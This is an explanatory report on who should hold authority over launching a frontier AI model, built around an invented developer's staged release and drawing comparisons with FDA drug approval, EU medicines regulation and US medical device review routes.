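# Who should hold authority over the decision to deploy a frontier model

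## What counts as deploying a frontier model, and what forms can authority over it take?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that matches or exceeds the most capable models available at the time. A small number of companies build such models, and the company that builds one usually decides whether people can use it. The company's safety staff and directors, outside testers, and governments whose citizens would suffer if the model helped someone attack a hospital's computers also have some claim to a part in the decision. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes the decision as covering whether, how, and under what conditions a model is released. Disputes about who should make it are hard to follow without a fixed vocabulary, because people use "deploy", "veto" and "approval" to mean quite different things.

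The definition of a frontier model above is close to the one in the safety commitments that AI companies made at the AI Seoul Summit (2024). An older definition is based on danger instead of rank. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) counted any highly capable general model that could have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety, even if nobody had found those abilities yet. A model that led the field two years ago is no longer on the frontier by the first definition, but it is as dangerous as it was then, so it could still count under the second. However, Anderljung and colleagues conceded that their wording was too imprecise for regulation, and ranking is useful for launch decisions because it picks out the models that nobody has experience with yet.

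### The stages of deployment

Deployment means putting a model to use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) separates deploying a system (a model plus the tools and interface that make it usable) from releasing the model itself for others to build on. The report also counts a developer's use of its own system as deployment.

This invented example illustrates the steps in a launch. A developer called Northmoor finishes training a model called Tarn in February. Tarn is unusually good at finding flaws in software, which helps both those who repair it and those who attack it.

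In March Northmoor's own engineers start using Tarn to write code and run experiments. This is internal deployment, which *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines as making a system available exclusively to the organisation that developed it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) gives reasons to treat this stage as more than a rehearsal. Developers often run "helpful-only" versions internally, which comply with any request, and an internal model may have permission to change the company's code or start training runs. The staff and the company's systems are the most directly exposed. Outsiders are also exposed if an employee misuses the model or the company loses control of it, as is everyone who later uses the models that Tarn helps to build. None of these outsiders would know, since internal use produces no customer complaints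 or press reviews. Northmoor can switch Tarn off in an afternoon, but the code Tarn has written stays in place until someone finds and removes it. There may be no launch date to argue about, because engineers can keep adjusting an internal model without ever issuing a version. It is partly unsettled whether laws written for products cover internal deployment.

In April twenty hospitals and security firms get a limited preview of Tarn. The model still runs on Northmoor's servers, so Northmoor can update or shut down every copy, and the people exposed are mainly those customers and anyone whose records or systems they handle. A preview is often meant to give defenders a head start. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) states that the head start is real only if the chosen defenders have their protection in place before the wider release and before attackers get an equivalent model elsewhere.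 Commey considers a preview followed by open weights, but the same condition applies if general access follows.

Some arithmetic shows how demanding this is. Suppose defenders need three months on average, attackers need a little over a year (Commey's baseline assumption), and both times follow an exponential distribution, meaning that the chance of finishing in the coming week never changes. The chance of a real head start is then

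μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

where μ is the defenders' rate (4 a year), λ the attackers' rate (0.95 a year) and τ the length of the preview in years. A two-month preview gives about 45%. Four months gives about 65%. Northmoor has a reason to choose the shorter one, though: in the game-theoretic model of *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026), the preview that a developer commits to shrinks as its cost of delay rises.

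In June, Northmoor opens general access, letting anyone with an account use Tarn through the company's servers. The whole public is now exposed to the risks, including people who have never heard of Tarn but whose clinic suffers an attack that Tarn made easier. General access is only partly reversible. Northmoor can still monitor use, cut off an abusive customer or withdraw the model, but it can't take back stolen data or what others have copied through distillation, which means training a second model on the outputs of a stronger one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that researchers have produced highly capable models this way from as few as 1,000 examples.

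In December Northmoor publishes Tarn's weights, the numbers learned in training that make the model work. Anyone can download them, run Tarn on their own machines and change it. A hospital, for example, can inspect and adapt the model without sending patient data to Northmoor. But *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the spread of risk from open weights as international and irreversible, and says users can remove safeguards fairly easily. If Northmoor finds a serious problem in January, it can publish a warning and a better version, but the December copies will still work.

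### Five powers over a launch

In the June launch, Northmoor's chief executive holds launch authority, which means Tarn cannot be launched without the chief executive's approval. A safety committee of the board holds a veto, so it can stop a launch that the chief executive has approved. If the chief executive does nothing, there is no launch, whereas if the committee does nothing, an approved launch goes ahead. An outside laboratory has a right to be consulted, so Northmoor must ask for its opinion but may ignore it. A government agency has a right to be notified, so Northmoor must tell it the launch date and test results but need not ask for its opinion. Northmoor's head of operations can withdraw Tarn after launch by cutting off access.

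Suppose the laboratory reports, a week before launch, that Tarn can break into hospital networks. The chief executive reads the report and launches anyway, the committee does not meet, and nobody has broken a rule. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction. It does not count warning, auditing, publishing or recommending as control, and requires an identifiable person who can stop the launch. This seems right as a test of whether somebody has a veto, but it slightly understates the value of notification, because advance notice lets an agency use whatever powers it already holds under other laws.

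A title doesn't reliably show what power someone holds. A company may set up a board to review releases, but *How to design an AI ethics board* (2023) argues that such a board's influence depends partly on whether its decisions are binding. Whether someone can override those decisions matters just as much. If Northmoor's chief executive may overrule the safety committee, the committee has a right to be consulted and can make a release harder, but it can't block one. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that each developer publish who holds each power, who can override them, and to which body the developer must report an override. The chief executive could still overrule the committee, but would have to explain the decision to someone.

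The power to withdraw the model is strong during the preview, because Northmoor controls every copy, but it has no force after December. Rosenbacke and colleagues conclude more generally that control over an irreversible decision exists only if someone can prevent or constrain it beforehand. For open weights, then, the only effective forms of authority are launch authority and vetoes, and each added veto is also another way for a harmless launch to be blocked.

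### Four launch rules

A law that gives an outside reviewer some say over a launch must also set when the reviewer acts. Under prior approval, Northmoor may not launch until the reviewer approves. The OECD calls this kind of licensing a "go or don't go" process and recommends using it sparingly because it can block entry to a market altogether. Under notice with a waiting period, Northmoor files its plans and may launch after, say, thirty days unless the reviewer objects. Under self-certification, Northmoor declares that Tarn complies with the rules and then launches. Under notice after launch, the lightest rule, Northmoor only has to tell the reviewer within a set time that it has released Tarn.

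| Rule | What the reviewer's silence means | Who has to prove what | Who pays if the reviewer is slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior approval | Tarn waits | Northmoor must show that Tarn is safe enough | Northmoor and the customers who want Tarn |
| Notice with a waiting period | Tarn launches when the period ends | The reviewer must find grounds to object in time | Northmoor and its customers until the period ends; after that, the people Tarn might harm |
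| Self-certification | Nothing; Northmoor needs no reply | Northmoor must have evidence for its declaration; a challenger must show that the declaration is false | The people Tarn might harm |
| Notice after launch | Nothing; Tarn is already in use | The reviewer must show a reason to act | The people Tarn might harm |

The rules differ most in the last column. Reviewers are often slow because they lack staff or the question is hard, and the choice of rule determines in advance who is harmed by the delay. Unless the rule also covers internal deployment, delays hurt Northmoor less than it might seem from the table, because its engineers keep using Tarn while the hospitals wait.

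Real rules blur these types, so the answers to the three questions in the table matter more than a rule's label. A legislature can set a deadline for prior approval and treat the regulator's silence as consent, which turns prior approval into notice with a waiting period. OECD's *Towards a roadmap for simplifying business licensing procedures* describes one reform that combined binding deadlines and rules on administrative silence with self-certification, in which sworn statements replaced permits for low-risk activities. Prior approval can also be light. Legal Planet's *The Role of Permits in the Regulatory State* (2014) separates specific permits from general permits, which require very little information from applicants. Under a general permit for all models of Tarn's type, Northmoor would have to do little more than file a form.

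Self-certification and notice after launch both depend on the power to withdraw a model. If the reviewer discovers in July that Northmoor's declaration was wrong, it can order Northmoor to cut off access, and the harm stops growing. If Northmoor had released the model's weights openly, the reviewer could fine the company but could not end the danger.

### The two errors, and who pays for them

Whoever decides can err by releasing a dangerous model or by blocking a safe one, or, less seriously, by delaying a safe one. Placing the burden of proof on the developer doesn't eliminate the first error. *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas* (Carpenter and Ting, 2007) models approval as a game between a firm and a regulator who knows less about the product. The firm can pay to run tests, whose results everyone sees, and then applies for approval or gives up. If the regulator approves a product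 of quality x, the firm gains x and the regulator gains x − k, where k is how much stricter the regulator is than the firm. In equilibrium, the regulator can deter the firm from submitting the worst products but cannot screen out those just below the standard. So if Tarn were slightly too dangerous, a competent reviewer might well approve it.

Northmoor's own judgement has a different weakness. Commey models a private developer's aim as profit minus χ times the expected harm, where χ is the share of the harm that the developer itself bears. A social planner counts all of the harm and all of the benefit. Suppose the June launch would earn Northmoor $300 million and produce $700 million in total benefit, including that profit, but cause $1 billion in expected harm. If χ is 20%, Northmoor expects to bear $200 million of the harm and come out $100 million ahead, so it launches, even though society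 has an expected loss of $300 million.

Two of the reasons χ would be so low come from *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984), a general analysis of accident law. The party that causes harm may be unable to pay for all of it, and its victims may never sue. Both are plausible for Tarn. A wave of attacks on hospitals could cost more than Northmoor is worth, and a hospital may never learn which model its attacker used. *Final Authority in AI Governance* (2026) calls the developer's position "authority without consequence". The gap can also produce the opposite error. Northmoor earns little from open weights, so it might withhold a harmless model that thousands of researchers would have used.

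Giving the decision to a public official replaces one distorted incentive with another. The official gets no share of the $700 million but takes much of the blame for a hospital outage. *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay*, a page by critics of the US drug regulator, attributes this kind of caution to visibility, since the victims of a wrong approval appear on television, while people harmed by a wrong refusal rarely find out. The page is advocacy and rests partly on anecdote, but the mechanism is believable. The effect would probably be weaker for Tarn than the page implies, because Northmoor knows exactly what a refusal costs it and can complain loudly. But Northmoor would be complaining about its own losses, and a hospital that never tried Tarn would not know what it had missed.

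According to the same page, wrongly blocking a product is worse than wrongly approving one, because people notice and correct wrong approvals but not wrong refusals. This argument partly holds for the June launch, since Northmoor can shut Tarn down once the harm appears. It fails for the December release, because nobody could correct the harm even if it came to light. If the release is refused in December, Northmoor can still publish in March.

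Even so, refusing to publish weights can also weaken security. In Commey's model, a restriction holds back only those who have no other route to a similar model. At the baseline rates, a well-resourced attacker has about a 39% chance of still lacking a substitute after one year, and an ordinary defender has about a 50% chance, so the restriction holds back ordinary defenders more than well-resourced attackers. It is most effective against opportunistic attackers, who have almost no other route. These rates are assumptions, not measurements. When Commey varied the inputs, controlled access, a preview followed by release, open weights with safeguards, and open weights with minimal restrictions each came out best under some inputs. Which error would be worse for Tarn depends on how quickly each group could find a substitute and how much damage or protection it would produce with it.

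## Who decides whether a new drug may be sold?

People who want a licensing agency for AI often call it "an FDA for AI", after the US Food and Drug Administration, which must approve a new medicine before anyone can sell it. From 1938 to 1962, the FDA had only a system of notice with a waiting period, under which a company could start selling a new drug 60 days after applying unless the agency objected. In 1960 a company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe, and the FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey delayed the application by repeatedly asking for more data. Thalidomide turned out to cause severe birth defects. In 1962 Congress switched to prior approval and also required proof that a drug works, so safety no longer depended on a reviewer objecting in time.

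### From the first human trial to the signature

Under section 355 of the drug law, in govinfo's *Title 21*, a company that has tested a drug only on animals may begin human trials 30 days after the FDA receives its plan and safety data, unless the agency blocks them with a "clinical hold". During those 30 days the company needs permission even to ship the drug to the trial's doctors, according to the regulation in FindLaw's *General requirements for use of an investigational new drug*. The agency can also order a hold later if the drug poses an unreasonable risk to the people in the trial. When the FDA was writing its rules on holds, one commenter wanted most holds to take effect only after the company had exhausted its appeals. The FDA answered that its procedures had to suit a process in which reviewers have little time to decide.

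So even this system of prior approval begins with a waiting period, after which a trial may start if the regulator has not objected. This default is easier to justify for a trial than for a sale, because a trial exposes a limited number of people, who have normally agreed to take part and whom doctors monitor.

If the trials go well, the company applies for approval, and it cannot sell the drug until the FDA grants it. The application contains full reports of the trials, the drug's composition, the manufacturing methods and the proposed label. The FDA must refuse if the drug looks unsafe, if there is too little information to tell whether it is safe, or if there is no "substantial evidence" that it has the effect claimed on its label. The law defines substantial evidence as adequate and well-controlled investigations from which qualified experts could fairly and responsibly conclude that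 the drug works. The FDA has traditionally expected two such trials, but the law allows it to accept one trial plus confirmatory evidence.

The statute gives the FDA 180 days to approve the drug or offer the company a hearing, and the two sides can agree on longer. In practice, the deadlines that matter come from a 1992 deal in which drug companies agreed to pay fees and the FDA promised faster decisions. The FDA aims to decide 90% of applications within ten months, or six months for priority drugs, although no law requires it to (KFF Health News, *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*, 2008). Average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 in 2001. The companies help set these targets, since the FDA negotiates each renewal of the programme with them. The latest talks ended in May 2026 (Al-Faruque, *This Week at FDA*, 2026).

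When a drug is difficult to judge, the FDA may ask an advisory committee of outside experts to vote in public, but it doesn't have to follow the vote. Zhang, Schwartz and Ross (2019) found that between 2008 and 2015 the agency departed from 22% of its committees' recommendations, usually by being stricter than the committee.

FDA's *New Drug Applications, Abbreviated New Drug Applications, and their Supplements* (2026), an internal order issued in March, lists the officials who may then sign the approval. For a drug with a new active ingredient, the signature must come from the director or deputy director of an office, such as the one for cardiology, or from someone more senior. Heads of divisions, one level down, can approve other new drugs, and supervisors can approve some changes in manufacturing. None of these officials may pass the authority further down.

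### Who can overrule the person who signs

The statute gives the power to the Secretary of Health and Human Services (the Health Secretary), a politician whom the president appoints, and does not mention office directors. The Secretary has delegated nearly all of it to the Commissioner, who heads the FDA, but has kept the right to approve certain regulations, including those that raise highly significant public issues (FDA, *Delegations of Authority to the Commissioner of Food and Drugs*, 2023). The Commissioner has in turn delegated authority to other officials, including the office directors who sign approvals, but "may continue to exercise all delegated authority" (FDA, *General Redelegations of Authority from the Commissioner to Other Officers*, 2024).

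Withdrawing a drug's approval normally requires notice and the opportunity for a hearing, which can take months or years. If a drug is an imminent hazard to public health, however, the Secretary can suspend its approval at once and offer the hearing afterwards. The statute (on govinfo) forbids the Secretary to delegate this power. Joseph Califano, then Secretary, used it in 1977 against phenformin, a diabetes drug that could cause a fatal build-up of acid in the blood.

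A company can challenge the refusal or withdrawal of a drug's approval in a federal appeals court within 60 days, but the court must accept the Secretary's findings of fact if substantial evidence supports them. The same section of the law provides no equivalent appeal for people who think the FDA should have refused approval.

### What happened when superiors overruled reviewers

In the best-known case of a Health Secretary overruling the FDA, Kathleen Sebelius blocked wider sale of Plan B One-Step, an emergency contraceptive, in December 2011. The FDA was ready to let girls of any age buy it without a prescription. Sebelius ordered the agency to refuse, saying the company had not shown that the youngest girls could use it properly. Commissioner Margaret Hamburg complied, but said publicly that the evidence supported approval. In April 2013 a federal judge, Edward Korman, called Sebelius's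 decision politically motivated and scientifically unjustified and ordered the FDA to lift the age limits. The FDA approved sale without age limits that June, 18 months after the override.

Other overrides have favoured approval. In 2016 Janet Woodcock, who ran the FDA's drug centre, approved eteplirsen for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal muscle-wasting disease, over the objections of her reviewers. The main study included 12 boys, and the drug raised a missing muscle protein to about 1% of the normal level. Ellis Unger, a senior official who had recommended refusal, appealed to Commissioner Robert Califf, who deferred to Woodcock. This was an accelerated approval, which rests on a sign that a drug will probably help and requires the company to confirm the benefit later. The company missed the FDA's 2021 deadline for the confirmatory trial.

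In 2021, the FDA granted accelerated approval to aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug, because it cleared protein deposits from the brain. Ten of the 11 members of the advisory committee had voted that the evidence did not show a benefit, and the eleventh was uncertain. Three committee members resigned, Medicare (the public insurer for older Americans) paid for the drug only within clinical trials, and the manufacturer, Biogen, discontinued it in 2024. The FDA never reversed its decision, but Medicare in effect vetoed the drug, which the advisory committee had no power to do.

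Elevidys, a gene therapy for Duchenne, had the most serious aftermath. In 2024 Peter Marks, who ran the FDA's centre for biologics (vaccines, gene therapies and similar products), overruled his staff and widened the approval from four- and five-year-olds to nearly all patients aged four or over, including those who could no longer walk. The main trial had missed its primary goal. In 2025 two teenagers who could not walk died of liver failure after treatment. On 18 July the FDA asked the manufacturer, Sarepta, to stop all shipments. Sarepta refused, saying it would keep supplying patients who could walk, but gave in three days later. The FDA soon allowed shipments to those patients again. In November it limited the approval to patients who could walk and added its strongest warning to the label.

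Sarepta could refuse because the FDA had only made a request, not issued an order. Under the rules for biologics, the Commissioner could also suspend a licence that endangers health. Sarepta needed the agency's goodwill for its other products too. A regulator without the power to suspend or a company's need for its goodwill would have had to wait for Sarepta to change its mind.

In a more recent dispute, the FDA approved Forzinity, a drug for the rare Barth syndrome, in September 2025 although eight reviewers had recommended against it, according to a Reuters report that Al-Faruque (2025) summarised in *This Week at FDA*. In 2026 the acting head of the drug centre, Tracy Beth Høeg, reportedly disagreed with staff who wanted to widen the use of the diabetes drug Tzield. The manufacturer then asked the FDA to take Tzield out of a fast-review programme, according to BioSpace's *Interim CDER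 head Høeg is out days after Makary*.

Outsiders know about many of these disagreements because Congress has required the FDA since 2007 to publish a review of each newly approved active ingredient, recording disputes within the team and how officials resolved them. This resembles the duty to report overrides that Rosenbacke and colleagues want for AI developers. The FDA requirement covers only approvals, so a wrong refusal is harder to detect. The FDA began publishing its refusal letters more widely in 2025 but appears to have paused this by November 2026 (Liu, 2026, *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures*).

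### The FDA's turnover in 2025 and 2026

Delegated authority also passes to someone new when an official leaves. PharmaSource's *FDA Shakeup Continues* counts Høeg as the fifth person to run the drug centre in roughly 16 months. The agency removed her in May 2026, days after Commissioner Marty Makary resigned. Her deputy, Michael Davis, took over and became permanent director in September (Al-Faruque, 2026, *FDA names permanent CDER, CBER directors, new deputy commissioner for AI*). The post of commissioner has been less settled. The White House withdrew its nominee, Heidi Overton, in November, and the acting commissioner, Kyle Diamantas, resigned effective 4 December. *HHS names new acting FDA commissioner* (Bascom and Cooper, 2026) identifies Sara Brenner as his successor.

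Makary had also tried to change how the FDA decides. His priority voucher pilot offered selected companies a decision in one or two months, with senior officials from several offices meeting to judge each application together. Liu reports that the agency has now quietly shelved the pilot.

It is hard to tell how much the turnover has changed decisions about drugs. *White House pulls nomination for FDA nominee Overton* (Gardner, 2026) reports that, according to analysts, the failed nomination shouldn't disrupt the agency. The loss of reviewers may matter more. *The FDA has over 1k open jobs* (Bilodeau, 2026) reports that the agency had over 1,000 open jobs in November 2026, after a mass departure of staff the year before.

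### How the European Union separates advice from decision

In the European Union, scientists from the member states assess the applications for most new medicines, through the Committee for Medicinal Products for Human Use. The committee has 210 days to give an advisory opinion, not counting pauses while the company answers questions. The European Commission, the EU's executive, then makes the legally binding decision, and must explain its reasons in detail if it departs from the opinion.

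The Commission almost always follows the committee's advice, though it can ask the committee to reconsider. In 2024 the committee advised against renewing the approval of ataluren, another Duchenne drug, after later trials failed to confirm its benefit. The Commission sent the opinion back and asked the committee to look at the evidence again. The committee again advised against renewal, and in March 2025 the Commission let the approval end. Patients kept access for about another year during the delay.

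The committee also gave negative opinions on eteplirsen in 2018, aducanumab in 2021 and Elevidys in 2025, all drugs that FDA leaders had approved against internal or outside advice. The European structure makes an override more awkward, because the Commission would have had to contradict a separate body in writing, whereas Woodcock and Marks overruled their own subordinates. The three opinions don't prove that the European structure leads to better decisions, since the committee applied different rules and in some cases saw later evidence.

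### The vetoes that law places inside the company

Even after regulators approve a drug's recipe, a factory can make a batch incorrectly. US regulations (21 CFR 211.22) therefore require every drug manufacturer to have a quality control unit with the authority to approve or reject ingredients, packaging, labels and finished drugs. The unit also reviews production records to make sure that the company has fully investigated any errors. The company cannot lawfully release a batch without the unit's approval, even if a production manager has a late order to fill.

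The company chooses who sits in the unit and pays them, which looks like a weak basis for independence. Criminal penalties partly make up for this. The law treats a drug as adulterated if its maker broke the manufacturing rules, even if nothing is wrong with the pills, and shipping an adulterated drug is a crime. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a chief executive who had the authority to prevent a violation of the same statute and failed to do so. An executive who overrides the unit therefore takes a personal risk. But much of the enforcement is milder. Al-Faruque noted that in 2025 the FDA sent the generic drug maker Apotex a warning letter for violations that included failing to investigate potential manufacturing problems.

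EU law gives a named individual a veto over the release of each batch of a drug. Directive 2001/83/EC requires every manufacturer to have at least one Qualified Person, with a relevant degree and normally at least two years of practical experience. They must certify in a register that each batch complies with the law and with the drug's approval before the company can release it. The authorities can suspend a Qualified Person who neglects these duties, so signing under pressure puts their career at risk.

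Both vetoes are narrower than they sound. A Qualified Person who thinks a drug does more harm than good cannot stop it for that reason if the batch matches what the regulator approved. This narrowness probably helps the veto survive inside a business, because whoever rejects a batch can point to a written specification that the company itself submitted and doesn't have to win an argument about whether the product is worth selling.

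### What the company must report after approval

Trials are too small to reveal rare harms, so companies must keep reporting harms after a drug is approved. If a US company learns of a reaction that is both serious and unexpected, it must tell the FDA within 15 calendar days. "Serious" includes death, a threat to life, a hospital stay, lasting disability and birth defects, and "unexpected" means that the label doesn't mention the reaction. The company must report even if it doesn't believe its drug was the cause, and a report does not count as an admission. This prevents disputes over blame, a common reason for delay, from holding up reports. The company files less urgent reports every quarter for three years and then once a year. If it repeatedly or deliberately fails to make required reports, the FDA can withdraw the approval.

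Changes to an approved drug fall into tiers, which between them use most of the launch rules from the previous section.

| Type of change | Example | When the company may sell the changed drug |
|---|---|---|
| Major | A new formula | After the FDA approves the change |
| Moderate | A new container that does not affect quality | 30 days after the FDA receives notice, unless it objects |
| Moderate, with immediate effect | A stronger warning on the label | As soon as the FDA receives notice |
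| Minor | Removing a colouring | At once, with a mention in the next annual report |

The company first judges which tier applies. If it chooses the tier with a 30-day wait, the FDA can reply that the change needs full approval. The company can strengthen a warning immediately because a delay would leave patients exposed to the risk.

### Do deadlines make approvals less safe?

In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn examined whether drugs that the FDA approved just before its deadline were more likely than drugs approved at other times to later receive a severe "black box" warning or leave the market for safety reasons. The FDA objected that it could not reproduce the numbers, and a deputy director of its drug centre said the agency approves the vast majority of drugs at or just before the deadline, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug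 data disputed*. Carpenter admitted to missing four or five warnings but said the FDA's own records had gaps too. In the corrected figures, reported in KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*, 15% of 88 drugs approved near the deadline had a severe safety problem, against 5% of 226 others. That is about 13 drugs against 11, so reclassifying a few cases could change the result noticeably. The two sides also seem to have defined "near the deadline" differently, since only 28% of the drugs in Carpenter's data counted as near it.

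A larger analysis, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012), first checked whether deadlines change the timing of decisions. Before the deadlines existed, approvals did not bunch. Under the 12-month deadline for standard drugs, approvals surged in the twelfth month, and when the deadline moved to ten months, the surge moved with it. Among 337 drugs, those approved in the last two months before the deadline had 3.27 times the odds of a later black box warning and 6.92 times the odds of a safety withdrawal. The standard errors are large, implying 95% ranges of roughly 1.2 to 8.7 for warnings and 1.5 to 32 for withdrawals.

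Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli also challenged this in *Time Enough for Safety*. Nardinelli was an economist at the FDA, which had an interest in the answer, but their criticism was specific. They corrected what they called clear errors in the data, added other plausible explanations to the analysis, and found no robust or statistically significant link.

*Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing and colleagues, 2017) makes it harder to attribute the whole pattern to one group's data. It covers 222 new drugs and biologics that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010 and counts withdrawals, new black box warnings and safety communications. These events affected 32% of the products. The rate was 1.90 times as high for products approved near the deadline (95% range 1.19 to 3.05), but less than half as high for those that the FDA reviewed in under 200 days. A fast review therefore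 doesn't seem dangerous in itself, but hurrying at the end might be, perhaps because officials rush the label or skip the advisory committee. Alternatively, easy drugs may get through early while troublesome ones take all the available time, in which case the drugs approved near the deadline would have been riskier to begin with. None of these studies could assign deadlines at random, so they can't rule this out.

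Drugs approved early on thinner evidence need monitoring after they go on sale. The FDA later took safety action on 36 of 52 new cancer drugs that received accelerated approval from 2011 to 2020, typically about two years after approval, according to *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval*. Most of these actions added warnings, and only two drugs left the market for safety reasons.

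### What does waiting cost?

In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), Sam Peltzman tried to measure the 1962 law's net effect on consumers. The number of new drugs fell from more than 40 a year in the decade before the law to about 16 a year afterwards. Peltzman used earlier market trends to predict how many would have appeared without the law, and attributed essentially the whole drop to it. He valued the missing drugs by what patients had been willing to pay for earlier ones, then subtracted the money that patients no longer wasted on drugs that didn't work. He concluded that, on balance, the law harmed consumers about as much as a 5% to 10% tax on medicines would.

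Critics pointed out that the decline had begun before 1962 and that other countries saw one too. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas (1978) compared the United States with Britain, which had looser rules. During the 1960s the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain. If the US decline would have matched Britain's without the stricter rules, US regulation roughly doubled the cost of a new drug, a large effect but much less than the whole decline. Peltzman's measure of value is also open to doubt, because sales reflect advertising as well as health, and he had little way to put a dollar value on a disaster like thalidomide that the law might prevent.

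The fee programme of 1992 allowed a more direct test, because it sped up reviews without changing the standard of evidence. Philipson and colleagues (2008) estimated that faster access saved the equivalent of up to 310,000 years of life, while drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons caused the loss of at most 56,000. On these figures, the old delays were clearly too long. But they calculated the benefit by converting the drugs' economic value into years of life, so it has the same problem as Peltzman's sales figures, and their estimate of the harm leaves out drugs that stayed on sale with new warnings.

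Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) asked how strict the standard of evidence should be. The usual standard accepts a 2.5% chance of approving a drug that doesn't work. They weighed the harm of a wrong approval against the harm of a wrong refusal, disease by disease. For pancreatic cancer, which kills quickly and has few treatments, the best threshold was around 25%, ten times the usual one. For prostate cancer it was below 2%, slightly stricter than current practice. So the FDA could be too cautious about one disease and too lax about another. But the calculation assumes that companies would submit the same drugs whatever the threshold. If strict review deters weak applications, as in Carpenter and Ting's model, a threshold of 25% would probably attract weaker drugs.

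## How do medical device rules match the reviewer to the risk?

Medical devices range from tongue depressors to pacemakers, so Congress decided in 1976 to make review stricter for riskier devices. A new brand of tongue depressor, unlike a new drug, can go on sale in the United States without anyone's approval. Congress acted after reports that a contraceptive device placed in the womb had harmed thousands of women, according to Medical Design Briefs' *FDA Notes 40th Anniversary of Medical Device Amendments*.

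### Three classes and four routes to market

Under the U.S. Code's *Classification of devices intended for human use*, class I is for devices that need only "general controls", basic duties such as registering with the FDA, labelling honestly and reporting harm. A bandage maker usually registers the product and starts selling it, which is close to self-certification. Class II devices, such as infusion pumps, also need "special controls", such as a performance standard or a patient registry. Class III is for devices, such as pacemakers, that sustain life, are important for preventing serious damage to health, or may pose an unreasonable risk, when general and special controls can't give reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness.

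| Route | Typical device | What the FDA must find | Legal clock | Usual total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exempt (most of class I) | Bandage | Nothing | None | None |
| 510(k) notification (most of class II) | Infusion pump | The device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market | Company files 90 days before selling | Four to five months |
| De Novo request | The first software of its kind, with moderate risk | Class I or II controls are enough | 120 days | Often close to a year |
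| Premarket approval (class III) | Pacemaker | Evidence gives reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness | 180 days | Often a year or more |

The usual times are rough, and they exceed the legal ones mainly because the FDA stops its clock while a company answers questions.

Premarket approval works much like drug approval. It normally involves clinical trials and a factory inspection, and may include review by a panel of outside experts. If the FDA doesn't follow the panel's recommendation, it must give the company its reasons in writing. Moving a type of device into a lower class changes the review for every later device of that type, so only the director of the FDA's device centre or a more senior official can legally order it.

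### Why a 510(k) notification works as a permission

The 510(k) route is a form of prior approval with an easier test than premarket approval. It is named after the section of the law that requires companies to notify the FDA 90 days before they start selling a device. By law, every device of a type that was not on the market before May 1976 is in class III by default. A new infusion pump leaves class III only if the FDA finds "by order" that it is substantially equivalent to an earlier device, a requirement that Congress added in 1990. If day 90 passes without an order, the pump is still a class III device without premarket approval, and selling it is illegal.

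To pass the test, the new device must have the same intended use as the earlier one, which the FDA calls the predicate. If its technology differs from the predicate's, the company must also provide data showing that the new device is as safe and effective and raises no different questions of safety. The company usually doesn't need a clinical trial.

The predicate may have reached the market the same way, so a long chain of small differences can end in a device that nobody has tested in patients. DePuy's ASR total hip implant went on sale in the United States in 2005 through a 510(k) without a clinical trial. DePuy recalled it in 2010, after about one in eight patients had needed another operation within five years. Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg (2013) traced its predicates through decades of designs, including some that surgeons had abandoned because they failed too often. The law bars a company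 from using a predicate that the FDA has removed from the market or that a court has found adulterated or misbranded, but not one that the manufacturer withdrew by choice.

A device with no predicate would stay in class III even if it were fairly harmless. The De Novo route lets the FDA put it in class I or II, and the device can then serve as a predicate for others. The first company therefore has to show which controls are enough, and its competitors can follow with a 510(k).

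### Did the lighter route let dangerous devices through?

Zuckerman, Brown and Nissen (2011) examined the 113 device recalls from 2005 to 2009 that the FDA had put in its most serious category, for faults that could cause serious harm or death. (The FDA calls these "class I recalls", although class I devices are the safest.) Eighty of the devices (71%) had reached the market through the 510(k) route, 21 had premarket approval, and eight had been exempt from review. They concluded that the FDA was sending devices that could kill through a review designed for moderate risks.

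AdvaMed, the industry's trade association, replied that these counts ignored how many devices each route had let through. It cited Ralph Hall, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, who had found that fewer than 0.5% of 510(k) submissions led to a recall of this kind. Hall also argued that most of the faults arose after the FDA's review, for instance in manufacturing, so a stricter review would not have caught them.

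The industry was right that recall counts should be compared with the number of devices each route let through. According to a 2009 report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, the FDA cleared about 12,160 devices through the 510(k) route in fiscal years 2003 to 2007 and gave about 170 original premarket approvals. The 510(k) route let through roughly 70 times as many devices but had only about four times as many serious recalls, so the rate of serious recalls was much higher among devices that had passed the stricter premarket review. The recall and clearance figures don't cover exactly the same period, and some recalled devices were older, but the gap is too large to be explained by these differences.

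This doesn't show that strict review is useless, because a faulty pacemaker is much more likely to kill someone than a faulty thermometer. To settle the dispute, someone would have to judge whether a trial or a factory inspection would have revealed the fault behind each of the 80 recalls. The Institute of Medicine, which advised the government on health, made an argument in its own 2011 report that didn't depend on counting recalls. It argued that comparing a device with its predicate cannot establish that either one is safe. It recommended replacing the 510(k) route, but the FDA kept it.

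### How an approved device may change

If a company changes a 510(k) device, it decides for itself whether the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or is a major change in the intended use. If so, it files a new 510(k). If not, it records the change in its files and keeps selling the device without telling the FDA.

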